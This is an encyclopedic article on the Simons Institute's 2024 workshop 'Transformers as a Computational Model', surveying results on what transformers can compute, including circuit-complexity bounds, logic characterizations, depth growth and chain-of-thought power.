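# The Simons Institute Workshop on Transformers as a Computational Model

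## The workshop and the question it asked

"Transformers as a Computational Model" was a research workshop held in autumn 2024 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, California. It was about the transformer, the type of neural network used in almost all large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train transformers to predict text, but the theorists at the workshop treated them as abstract computers, like the older finite automaton and Turing machine. They wanted to know what a transformer can and cannot compute, and how much of what it can compute is actually learned in training.

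A language model is usually viewed as a statistical object rather than a computational one. *Two views of a language model* (Cotterell, 2026) contrasts these views. In the statistical view, a model is a probability distribution over strings, and a good one predicts unseen text well. In the computational view, it is a machine that either implements a given algorithm or doesn't. A model that does well by one standard usually does well by the other, except on rare or highly structured inputs, where good average prediction is no evidence that the model implements the right algorithm.

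### The special year and the speakers

The workshop was part of a Simons program on large language models and transformers that ran through the 2024-25 academic year. The program opened with introductory lectures at a "boot camp" in early September 2024. Ganguli (2024) gave a physics and neuroscience perspective in *On large language models and transformers*, and Ankur Moitra of MIT explained the architecture in *How Do Transformers Work?*. IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal, co-organized the second half, from January to May 2025. IVADO (2024) announced a scientific committee for that half that included Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi, Boaz Barak and Shafi Goldwasser.

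In describing the year's aims, IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers* lists linguistics, neuroscience and cognitive science among the fields that language models have unsettled. It also includes "very concrete questions about transformers as models of computation", such as how to reduce the computation needed for training until it grows almost linearly with input length. Another question concerned scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's prediction error and its size, data and training computation. The aims also included alignment, which concerns the gap between human values and what drives an AI system's decisions. Alignment had its own workshop in April 2025, IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, on keeping a superintelligent language model safe.

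Class Central, an online catalogue of courses and lectures, soon listed recordings of the autumn talks. Three of its entries include the workshop's name. *Transformers as a Computational Model* is a lecture by Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI. *Towards Understanding Modern Alchemy* is a lecture by Ekin Akyürek of MIT on how transformers learn an artificial language from examples in their input. Class Central lists Misha Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, as the third speaker.

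The catalogue also lists three lectures closer to classical theory. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Will Merrill of New York University related transformers to a class of shallow circuits. In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, Daniel Hsu of Columbia University compared layers of attention with rounds of communication between many computers. In *Transformer Expressivity and Formal Logic*, David Chiang of the University of Notre Dame connected transformers with systems of logic.

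The institute posted several other related talks. By 17 October, AcademicRunPlaylist (2024), a newsletter whose writer logs the lectures he hears while running, had listed talks by Eran Malach and Philippe Rigollet. Another issue lists talks by Simran Arora, Albert Gu and Bingbin Liu. Malach and Gu both compared transformers with state-space models, a rival design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. Liu spoke on the limitations of the attention mechanism in step-by-step reasoning, and Rigollet on how clusters emerge in self-attention dynamics.

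### Biderman's dissent

Biderman challenged the workshop's premise in her talk, "What Was Revolutionized by the 'Transformer Revolution'?" She argued that the transformer set off a revolution in how people develop machine-learning systems, but that the architecture is not inherently special. From this she drew research questions about memorization, evaluation, and mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what goes on inside a trained network), using examples from her own recent papers.

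If she is right, a theorem about attention describes a convenient part that another part could have replaced. Some evidence supports her. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that large pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch, and concluded that a theory of language models has to cover data and training as well as architecture. Cotterell also points out that, under one standard simplification, transformers recognize fewer formal languages than recurrent networks, the older design that reads one token at a time, yet routinely outperform them.

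But the architecture provably differs from its rivals. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024), the paper behind Hsu's lecture, identified basic tasks that a fairly shallow transformer can solve and several other sequence models cannot solve efficiently. In *Computational Benefits and Limitations of Transformers and State-Space Models*, Malach presented theory and experiments in which transformers beat state-space models at copying and retrieving text. Transformers are also easier to train in parallel, which is a large part of why people could scale them up. So the strong version of Biderman's claim, that any decent network would have done as well, looks doubtful, but a weaker version, that the architecture alone explains little about today's models, is much harder to dismiss.

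### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. These are words or pieces of words in practice, but theoretical work usually uses single symbols, so the string 1011 is four tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, by adding a vector for the symbol to a vector for its position. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per position.

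The characteristic step in a layer is attention. For every position the network multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. In the notation of Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, position *i* then computes

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{i,l}}}, \qquad y_i = W^{(O)} \sum_{j} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j .$$

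The score $s_{i,j}$ measures how well the query at position *i* matches the key at position *j*, and $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of entries in each of those vectors. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of all the values, multiplied by one more learned matrix. A layer runs several of these attention "heads" in parallel and adds their outputs to the position's existing vector. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, so information moves between positions only through attention.

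Suppose an attention head's parameters give every position the same score, and the value at each position is the symbol there. On the string 1011, every attention weight is 1/4, so the head returns (1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4, the share of 1s in the string. The head computes this share in a single step, however long the string is.

Proving things about softmax is awkward, so many theorists replace it with hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions. Unique hard attention picks one position and breaks ties by a rule such as "take the leftmost". On the input 1011 with equal scores, it returns the first symbol, 1. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among the tied positions, so it returns 3/4, as softmax would. Real models use softmax, though *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument that average-hard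 attention is a realistic approximation of trained transformers.

The theorems also depend on masking and on whether the model uses a chain of thought. In an encoder, such as Google's older model BERT, every position can draw on every other. In a decoder, the design behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the network sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. In a decoder, each pass yields one token, which the decoder appends to its input before running again. The tokens it writes this way before its answer are its chain of thought.

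The other choice is numerical precision. Numbers with unlimited digits could hold unlimited information, which would make the network unrealistically strong. A fixed number of bits makes it too weak. When a head spreads its attention evenly over *n* positions, each weight is 1/*n*, which rounds down to zero for long enough strings. The common compromise is log precision, where the number of bits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. For an input of length 256,000, the base-2 logarithm is only about 18.

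### Strings of any length

Theorists compare transformers with other machines on the simplest kind of task, answering yes or no about a string. The transformer converts its final vector at one position, usually the last, into a probability, and accepts the string if the probability is at least 1/2. The set of strings it accepts is the formal language it recognizes.

Two languages over the symbols 0 and 1 come up repeatedly. PARITY contains the strings with an odd number of 1s, and MAJORITY contains those in which more than half the symbols are 1s. The string 1011 has three 1s out of four, so it belongs to both. The head above computes the average, 3/4, so deciding MAJORITY only requires checking that this is more than 1/2. The average is much less useful for PARITY, because changing one symbol in a string of a hundred always flips the answer but moves the average by only 1/100.

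A recognizer has to be right on strings of every length, with the same weights. Actual models have a maximum input length, but Strobl and colleagues give several reasons to study unbounded length. With a maximum length, every language is finite, and most of the distinctions between kinds of machine disappear. They also point out that the practical maximum keeps growing, and that some of the theoretical limits seem to affect transformers even on short inputs. In one experiment they cite, transformers failed to learn PARITY on strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

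### Circuits

The Boolean circuit has turned out to be the most useful yardstick for a forward pass. It is a network of simple gates that pass on 0s and 1s without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, or the number of steps when all gates work in parallel. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a language needs a family of circuits, one for each input length. Theorists usually require that a simple rule generate the whole family.

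Circuits match transformers closely because a transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is. Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that circuits suit transformers better than the Chomsky hierarchy, the textbook ranking of grammars and automata, which fits machines that process a string one symbol at a time.

Three classes matter here, and in all of them the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length:

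- **AC0** has constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
- **TC0** also has constant depth, but adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1.
- **NC1** allows depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length, but its gates take at most two inputs.

PARITY, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, shows how they differ. An NC1 circuit can combine the symbols of 1011 in pairs, producing 1 if a pair has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The pair 10 gives 1 and the pair 11 gives 0. Combining those two results gives 1, so the total is odd. Each doubling of the string's length adds one round, so the number of rounds grows logarithmically. A TC0 circuit solves the problem in a constant number of steps by counting the 1s. With some constant inputs as padding, majority gates can test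 in parallel whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to four. For 1011, the first three tests succeed and the fourth fails, so the string has exactly three 1s, which is an odd number.

Researchers proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can compute neither PARITY nor MAJORITY. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) showed that transformers with unique hard attention recognize only languages in AC0, which rules out both tasks, while averaging hard attention is enough for MAJORITY.

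Every AC0 problem is in TC0, but some TC0 problems are not in AC0. Every TC0 problem is also in NC1, but nobody has proved that NC1 is larger than TC0. Altabaa and colleagues still treated this as a conjecture in October 2026, and many statements about what transformers cannot do depend on it.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All of this concerns expressivity, meaning which functions a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights. Upper bounds show that transformers can't do certain tasks, and lower bounds show that they can, usually by constructing a transformer that does the task. A proof that transformers stay inside TC0 is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that they can do everything in TC0.

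Learnability concerns which functions training finds. Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for it, since training can't find weights that don't exist, but the existence of good weights does little to guarantee that training will find them. PARITY is again the standard example. The TC0 upper bound does not rule out transformers computing it, but the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on it could not fit even their training examples.

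Two later meetings took up the same questions. Chiang helped organize a week-long seminar in July 2025 at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. *Theory of Neural Language Models*, the seminar report by Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, notes that learnability had received comparatively little formal work. One working group agreed that the normal scientific loop, in which theory makes predictions and experiments correct the theory, was "not yet well established". *What Can('t) Transformers Do?*, a 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, invited experiments designed to test or falsify theoretical claims, and Merrill was among the announced keynote speakers. Two of its four organizers, Tobias Schnabel and Kiran Tomlinson, later co-wrote the 2026 paper with Altabaa, which checks seven theories of the transformer against experiments.

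## What one forward pass can and cannot compute

The main limit on the forward pass comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), the paper behind Merrill's lecture. In it, Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal of the Allen Institute for AI proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with log precision and a fixed number of layers. One pass of such a transformer can therefore solve only problems in TC0, whatever its weights and however it turns scores into attention.

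Their circuits are also uniform, meaning that a single Turing machine with very little memory can output the right circuit for every input length. Earlier bounds lacked this property. Without uniformity, each input length can have its own unrelated circuit with the answers built in, and such families can solve problems that no algorithm can.

### The proof, layer by layer

The argument relies mainly on log precision. A vector of *c* log *n* bits has at most 2^(*c* log *n*) = *n*^*c* possible values, which is polynomial in *n*. A polynomial-size circuit can therefore compute any function of the vector with a lookup table, using one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit. The circuit has depth 3, including a layer of NOT gates at the bottom.

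A table won't work for the sums in attention, because they depend on all *n* positions at once and the table would need exponentially many rows. But adding up *n* numbers is a classic TC0 task, and this is where the proof needs majority gates. If the addition circuit has depth *s*, one layer of the transformer becomes:

1. a table that computes the score for each pair of positions (depth 3);
2. a sum of the scores, to normalize them (depth *s*);
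3. a table that divides each score by the sum and multiplies the result by that position's vector (depth 3);
4. a sum of the weighted vectors (depth *s*);
5. a table for the feed-forward network (depth 3).

That adds up to 9 + 2*s* per layer. With another 3 for turning the input tokens into vectors, a transformer with *L* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + *L*(9 + 2*s*). For 32 layers, the depth is 291 + 64*s*. Longer inputs make the circuit wider without changing its depth.

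### Shuffled cups and connected graphs

State tracking means following a system through a sequence of updates and reporting its final state. A simple example is reading a list of shuffles of five cups and reporting where each cup ends up. With two cups, the problem is PARITY, since each 1 in the string is a swap and the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With five cups, the order of the shuffles also matters, and nobody knows how to get the answer by counting. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-cup problem is as hard as any in NC1. If a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer could solve it at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

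One forward pass cannot solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points in a network, if TC0 differs from L, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with logarithmic memory. This is because connectivity in undirected graphs is as hard as any problem in L. Assuming that TC0 differs from L is safer than assuming that it differs from NC1, since L contains all of NC1 and TC0 could differ from L even if it equals NC1. Under the even weaker assumption that TC0 is not all of polynomial time (P), one forward pass cannot check whether a grammar supplied in the input can generate a given string.

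None of these separations seems to have been proved as of early December 2026, despite major advances in the field this autumn. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question, which a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have settled. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), they include a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, but that result doesn't bear on TC0. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, came in November. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called it the year's most important complexity result so far, but it concerns circuits that only add and multiply numbers, while Boolean circuits can also manipulate the individual bits.

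The Anthropic proof shows that the permanent, a matrix function defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, needs algebraic circuits of more than polynomial size. Log-precision transformers cannot compute the permanent, and this result needs no conjecture. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside TC0 under a strict version of uniformity, and later work placed log-precision transformers inside that version of TC0. For everyday problems like the five cups, the limits still depend on conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that this is partly because lower bounds for encoders would imply new lower bounds for a kind of constant-depth circuit, which would be a breakthrough.

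### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that the parallelism that makes transformers easy to scale also keeps them inside TC0. They proposed that any architecture as easy to parallelize as the transformer will face similar limits, and so will any model that people can train at massive scale. They called this the "parallelism tradeoff" and labelled it speculation. They also mentioned that the limits might help learning by narrowing the set of functions a network can learn, but said that they had no evidence for this.

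Alternatives to the transformer fit the pattern fairly well. A classical recurrent network updates its memory once per token, so it can follow five cups through any number of shuffles by storing their current order, but it must make the updates one after another. State-space models simplify the update so that a computer can process all the tokens in parallel. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), by Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal, showed that this simplification keeps common versions within TC0, so they have the same limitation as transformers in tracking the five cups.

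Transformers have an advantage at copying over models with a fixed-size memory. To repeat an arbitrary string of *n* bits, a model that reads it once needs a different memory state for each of the 2^*n* possible strings, which takes at least *n* bits. A fixed-size memory therefore fails on long enough strings. A transformer can use attention to look back at the string instead of compressing it. It finds the earlier place where the last few symbols occurred and copies the symbol that came next. This theory explains the advantage that Malach presented in his talk.

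### Logic and counting programs

TC0 is only an upper bound, and a loose one for many versions of the transformer. For some versions, researchers have used logic to characterize exactly which languages they recognize. Andy Yang, Chiang and Dana Angluin proved in 2024 that masked transformers with unique hard attention and no positional information recognize exactly the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that can be defined without counting modulo a number. The set of strings in which no *b* comes before an *a* is star-free, but the set of even-length strings and PARITY are not. The star-free languages are also those definable in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "every position since the last *b* holds an *a*". This logic suits these transformers because a hard-attention head can find the most recent position with some property and read what is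 there.

With fixed precision, softmax is weaker. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) studies masked softmax transformers that use the same number of bits at every input length and have no positional information. These match a fragment of temporal logic with a single operator, "at some earlier position". They can check that a string contains an *a*, later a *b* and later still a *c*, but not that its last symbol is an *a*. This is because they can imitate only automata that never return to a state they have left, and an automaton that keeps track of the latest symbol has to return to earlier states.

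Even checking whether a property holds "at some earlier position" takes some care to implement, because the attention weights round to zero when too many earlier positions have the property. Li and Cotterell add a second layer that attends only to positions that have the property and where the first head still worked. Only a limited number of positions can meet both conditions, so their weights don't round to zero.

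Their experiments agree with the theorem. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500 reached 100% accuracy on all five languages inside the class and on none of the seven outside it. Their best score on "what was the last symbol?" was 64.8%. But the transformers used 32-bit numbers, and at these lengths the attention weights never rounded to zero, so rounding can't fully explain the failures. Some of the agreement may come from which solutions training finds.

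Fixed precision also prevents a transformer from comparing counts. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the original 2017 design, in which one stack of layers reads the input and another writes the output. With floating-point numbers and no positional information, this design can test whether the input has exactly five *a*'s but not whether it has more *a*'s than *b*'s. With unlimited precision, it can do the second test but not the first.

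For transformers with enough precision to count, the most useful description is C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that have some property, add and compare the counts, and combine the results with AND, OR and NOT. MAJORITY takes three lines:

```
ones(i)   = number of positions j ≤ i that hold 1
zeros(i)  = number of positions j ≤ i that hold 0
accept(i) = ones(i) > zeros(i)
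```

At the last position of 1011, the counts are 3 and 1, so the program accepts. In a transformer, a head that attends evenly computes each count divided by *i*, and the feed-forward network compares the two. Yang and Chiang showed in 2024 that every C-RASP program compiles into a softmax transformer in this way, so C-RASP gives a lower bound on what transformers can do.

In 2025 they and Michaël Cadilhac made the match exact for transformers that round to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. A program's depth, meaning how deeply its counts are nested, corresponds to the number of layers. They then proved that deeper programs can do strictly more than shallower ones, so extra layers always add power to these transformers. Unlike the five-cups result, this result does not depend on a conjecture.

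### Depth that grows with the input

The TC0 proof fails if the number of layers grows with the input length. To find out how much depth the hard problems would need, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky compared transformers with a standard model of computing clusters, in which many machines split the input. In each round, every machine can do any computation on the data it holds, then exchanges a limited number of messages with the others. They showed that a transformer can simulate such a cluster using about one layer per round, and that a cluster can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers. These results hold when the network's width and each machine's memory can grow as a small power of the input length.

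Their main example is *k*-hop induction, which starts at the last symbol of a string and makes *k* hops. Each hop goes back to the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol, then moves one place to the right. In the string *decdbcaba*, the final *a* leads back to the *a* in seventh place, so the first hop lands on the *b* after it. The previous *b* is in fifth place, so the second hop lands on *c*. The third hop lands on *d* and the fourth on *e*, which is the answer for *k* = 4.

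Once the early layers have stored at every position where one hop from there leads, a transformer can follow four hops in two more layers. Take the chain 9 → 8 → 6 → 4 → 2, with places counted from the left. In the next layer, each position looks up the pointer stored where its own pointer leads, so place 9 now points to 6, and 6 points to 2. One more lookup takes place 9 straight to 2. Each layer doubles the number of hops, so the total depth is about log *k* plus a small constant. Sanford and colleagues also proved that much less depth is not enough for large *k*, unless the network is very wide or a widely believed conjecture is false. The conjecture is that a computing cluster needs a logarithmic number of rounds to tell one big cycle from two cycles of half the size. Recurrent networks do much worse, needing about *k* layers or a memory that grows with the input.

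The same doubling trick works for the five cups and for connectivity. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with logarithmic depth can recognize any regular language, which covers tracking any system with a fixed number of states. It combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For a longer input, the network repeats the same block of eight layers more times, so its weights don't depend on the input length. An earlier construction needed different weights for each length.

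For connectivity, the network stores whether each pair of points *i* and *j* is joined by a path of at most one step, then at most two, then at most four. At each later stage, it checks every possible midpoint *m* for a path from *i* to *m* and another from *m* to *j*, each within the previous stage's limit.

If doubling the input requires only a few more layers, a fixed number of layers can handle long inputs. When the weights may differ between layers, recognizing a regular language on strings of length *n* needs 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers, so 32 layers can handle strings of up to 64 symbols and 80 layers can handle up to 262,144. For graph connectivity the formula is 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉, which allows 128 points with 32 layers and about two billion with 80. But the connectivity construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, which is more than two million tokens for a graph with 128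 points. Context length would therefore limit the size of the graph long before depth did.

Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds such solutions, using the 60 even permutations of five objects. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. For each size of network, they recorded the furthest position at which the best run was still at least 95% accurate. With a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results roughly followed

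$$\text{layers} = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8,$$

so doubling the length cost about 4.8 layers, close to the 4 in the theory. On this line, going from 6 to 24 layers raises the reachable length from about 23 to about 310. Width was far less useful. At 6 layers, doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 gained only about seven positions. The width line rests on only four widths, so its exact slope shouldn't carry much weight, but the contrast with depth is hard to miss.

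Transformers with logarithmic depth still can't solve the hardest problems in P, such as checking a string against a grammar given in the input, unless every problem in P is highly parallelizable, which few theorists believe.

### Inputs of realistic length

One objection to the TC0 bound is that no one runs a language model on infinitely long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal raised it in 2022, noting that their negative results hold only for large enough inputs and that a transformer might easily solve the same problems on small ones. The depth formulas are one reply, because they give a number of layers for each input length instead of a general impossibility result. These numbers are only upper bounds, so a cleverer construction might need fewer layers.

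Another approach is to measure how large a model must be to recognize a language. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved that a hard-attention transformer can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent recurrent network or state-space model, and doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent finite automaton. The paper was one of two Outstanding Papers at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

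The proof uses attention to check a counter. One example uses strings that list every four-bit number in order, from 0000 to 1111, with a letter and a # after each. At each #, a head attends to the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. A small transformer can do this, yet the shortest string it accepts contains all 16 numbers, or 2^*N* numbers for *N* bits. Bergsträßer and colleagues stacked such lists into rows and had the transformer compare each entry with the one above it. This gave transformers of polynomial size whose shortest accepted string has length at least 2^(2^*N*), which is over four billion symbols for *N* = 5. If an automaton accepts any strings, the shortest has fewer symbols than the automaton has states, so an automaton that accepts the same strings as one of these transformers needs at least 2^(2^*N*) states. A recurrent network with *b* bits of memory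 has 2^*b* states, so it needs at least 2^*N* bits to match the transformer.

This only partly answers the objection about bounded inputs. The advantage over automata appears at realistic lengths, since a simple ten-bit counter takes 12,288 symbols and requires an automaton with over a thousand states. But the proof of the advantage over recurrent networks relies on the strings of doubly exponential length, which are too long for any model to process. The proof also concerns unique hard attention, and Bergsträßer and colleagues left softmax to future work.

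Compactness also makes these transformers hard to check. Deciding whether one accepts any string at all, or whether two of them recognize the same language, can take exponential memory. For deterministic finite automata, both questions take only polynomial time.

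## Chain of thought as added computation

The TC0 limit applies to a transformer that answers immediately. In a chain of thought, each token the model writes is fed into the first layer on the next forward pass, so the number of serial steps grows with the length of the text. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 32,000 layers of work in sequence.

For the PARITY example 1011, the model can write the running parity after each symbol: 1, 1, 0, 1. Each token depends only on the previous token and one input symbol. The token is 1 if exactly one of those two is 1. The last token is 1, so the answer is odd. A model can track the five cups the same way, by writing their order after every shuffle.

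### Simulating a Turing machine

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) extended this idea to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of an algorithm. A Turing machine has a fixed set of internal states and a head that moves along a tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed table determines which symbol it writes there, which state it enters and which way the head moves.

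The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the move. It never writes out the whole tape, so it has to recover the symbol under the head from this transcript. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the first five steps are:

| Step | Head at cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | *a* | right |
| 2 | 1 | *b* | right |
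| 3 | 2 | *c* | left |
| 4 | 1 | *d* | right |
| 5 | 2 | *e* | left |

The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is now at cell 1. It was also there at steps 2 and 4. Step 4 is more recent, so the cell holds *d*.

The difficulty is that attention computes averages instead of sums. Spreading attention evenly over the five moves gives 1/5, the cell number divided by the number of moves. At step 4, after three moves, the same cell came out as 1/3, and at step 2 it came out as 1. To make these match, Merrill and Sabharwal used layer normalization, an operation that transformers already use to rescale vectors. For cell *x* after *i* moves, the network forms the vector (*x*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*x*/*i*, −1/*i*) and rescales it to length 1, which cancels the *i*:

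$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\; 1,\; -x,\; -1)}{\sqrt{2x^2 + 2}} .$$

Cell 1 now gives (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 at every visit. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the cells are the same and smaller otherwise (about 0.95 for cells 1 and 2). Hard attention can therefore find the earlier visits to the current cell, and an extra term in the score favours the latest one. If no visit matches exactly, the cell is still blank. A separate head reads the input, which has its own tape. The feed-forward network then applies the machine's transition table and produces the next token.

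This construction assumes log precision, average-hard attention, masking that stops a position from attending to itself, and a slightly generalized layer normalization that can act on a chosen part of a vector. Some of these assumptions now look unnecessary. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that softmax transformers with log precision can simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be as long as needed.

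### What longer chains add

The power of a chain depends on how its length grows with the input length *n*.

| Tokens written | What the transformer can solve | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| about log *n* | only problems in TC0 | log precision, fixed-point numbers |
| about *n* | all regular languages, and some other problems | log precision, average-hard attention, generalized layer normalization |
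| polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems in P | the same as for about *n* tokens |
| unlimited | anything a Turing machine can solve | log precision, softmax attention |

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with logarithmic chains can solve only problems in L, those solvable with logarithmic memory. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tightened this bound to TC0 by having a circuit try every possible chain. For an input of 1,024 symbols, a chain of ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 has only 1,024 possibilities. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. With 1,024 tokens there are 2^1,024 possible chains, and the circuit becomes far too large.

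A transformer with a linear chain of thought can write down an automaton's state after each input symbol, so it can recognize any regular language. This includes the five cups problem, so linear chains add power if TC0 differs from NC1. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer by comparing each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes roughly *n*² time for a chain of *n* tokens, so a linear chain can't solve problems that need much more time.

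With polynomially long chains of thought, transformers and polynomial-time Turing machines can simulate each other. Merrill and Sabharwal believed this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. But polynomial chains can be very long. Their method for finding paths in a directed graph takes on the order of *n*² tokens, or about a million for an input of length 1,000. They conceded that running a large model polynomially many times is probably impractical.

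Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that chains help even without an assumption like TC0 ≠ NC1. As *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) explains, their theorem concerns a decoder with *L* layers, *H* heads of dimension *d* and *p*-bit numbers. In one pass it cannot apply *L* functions in sequence, each to the result of the last, if

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}} .$$

Writing out the intermediate results makes such tasks exponentially easier. But the inequality holds only for extremely long inputs. With one layer, one 64-dimensional head and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 1,024, so *n* must be at least 1,024^16, or 2^160.

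### One gate per token

Li and colleagues also found that a transformer can evaluate any Boolean circuit of polynomial size simply by writing one token per gate. The position vector at each token stores the type of the next gate and the places of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, and the feed-forward network computes the gate's output, which becomes the next token. Their example circuit computes NOT *x*₁ and then combines the result with *x*₂ in an AND gate. For *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, the chain is 1, 1.

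This works even with constant precision, where a single pass stays within AC0. AC0 provably cannot compute PARITY, so the chain's added power here does not depend on a conjecture. However, the circuit is stored in the position vectors, so each input length can need a different network.

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks that seem to need serial computation: combining permutations of five objects, squaring a number repeatedly modulo a prime, and evaluating circuits. Each training run used up to a million batches of 64 fresh examples. Without a chain of thought, accuracy on the permutations was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only networks with a chain solved this task well. On repeated squaring, a one-layer transformer with a chain was enough.

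A chain also gives a network more to learn from, which could explain the improvement. As a control, Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the same intermediate results at earlier positions, without feeding them back as input. These networks did worse than those with a real chain on all three tasks, though they worked well for moderately long inputs on addition modulo 7, a task in TC0. So the benefit seems to come from feeding the results back as input, at least when training and test inputs have the same length, as they did here.

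He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, erased models' chains of thought after the models had written them. Small transformers trained to combine the 60 even permutations of five objects were right at every tested length from 8 to 128 with their chains intact, but fell to chance without them. When open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost their chains, their scores on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop shows that the reasoning models used their chains, but not that every model would need one, because these models had learned to rely on a chain and nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those benchmarks.

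### How many steps a task needs

It is harder to prove that a task requires a chain of a certain length. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) began a systematic study of this problem in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* and found lower bounds that are tight up to logarithmic factors. One motivation was that transformers seem to need written steps in practice even for PARITY and multiplication, which are in TC0.

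In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) assumed that, wherever the input is cut in two, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individual tokens can cross from left to right while the model produces a token. The chain of thought for MAJORITY must then grow at least in proportion to the input. If it is too short, the model cannot distinguish two inputs with different answers at any step, so it gets one of them wrong. Searching a list for numbers that add up to a multiple of some *m* and finding a path in a directed graph also take linearly many tokens. Following a series of pointers can take fewer, because the chain only has to grow with the number of pointers.

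GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly linearly on the three tasks with linear bounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro used more tokens, and accuracy dropped substantially when Tomlinson and colleagues made the token budget too small. This fits the theory, but a model that worked through the input item by item would show the same growth.

The communication limit is debatable. With log precision, a single attention head can compute the average that decides MAJORITY without a chain of thought. PARITY should also be easy under this limit, because one bit can summarize everything to the left of the cut, but small transformers have great trouble learning it.

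### Padding tokens and looped layers

A model can also write meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, which give it more positions to work in. Their content is fixed in advance, so the model can process them all in one pass, and they add parallel computation but no serial steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that with polynomially many padding tokens, transformers with average-hard attention recognize exactly the languages in uniform TC0.

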